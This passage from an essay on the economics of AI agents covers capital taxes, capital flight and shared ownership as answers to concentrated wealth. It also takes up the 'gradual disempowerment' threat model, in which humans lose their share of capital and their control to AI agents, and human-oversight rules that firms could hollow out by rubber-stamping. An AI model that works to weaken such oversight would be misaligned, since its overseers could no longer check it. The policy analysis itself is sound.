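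Some critics think this outlook is too favourable to human owners. In a comment on the essay, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* cited Millidge and argued that AIs would know more than human investors about new kinds of capital, and that people's share would fall to roughly zero. A reader of Millidge's essay answered that this wouldn't happen if agents reliably worked for their owners, and compared that case to an industrial revolution in which many factory founders were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether developers can make agents loyal, though even loyal agents would preserve the existing inequality between people.

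### Taxes, shared ownership and human control

Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive tax on capital. If the largest fortunes grow by 10 percent a year and everyone else's capital grows by 7 percent, the largest fortunes' share of all capital keeps rising. A yearly tax of about 3 percent on those fortunes would stop the rise, and a higher tax would reduce their share. The tax would also discourage saving, which would slow growth more than it would today because saving would be the main source of growth.

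Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new money in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or within a year at a 100 percent return. Online businesses can move even faster, since an agent can rent a server abroad in minutes. A capital tax would therefore need international agreement, and a country that refused to join could grow large enough to ignore pressure from the rest.

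Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5 percent of income, so taxing them wouldn't raise enough to limit inequality. They see more promise in taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend. Governments could also make it easier for small savers to invest in private firms by pooling their money. That would help only people who have savings, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

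None of these measures would return control to people. If every citizen owned an equal share of a fund that agents managed, citizens would share the profits equally, but the agents would still decide how to invest. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate rules for that, including human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI systems owning assets. They expect such rules to be stopgaps, because firms have more reason to get around a rule when it reduces their profits more. In the advertising example, keeping a person in charge of the final decision meant losing one good plan in a hundred, which most firms could tolerate. But a firm could comply by paying someone to approve every plan without reading it.
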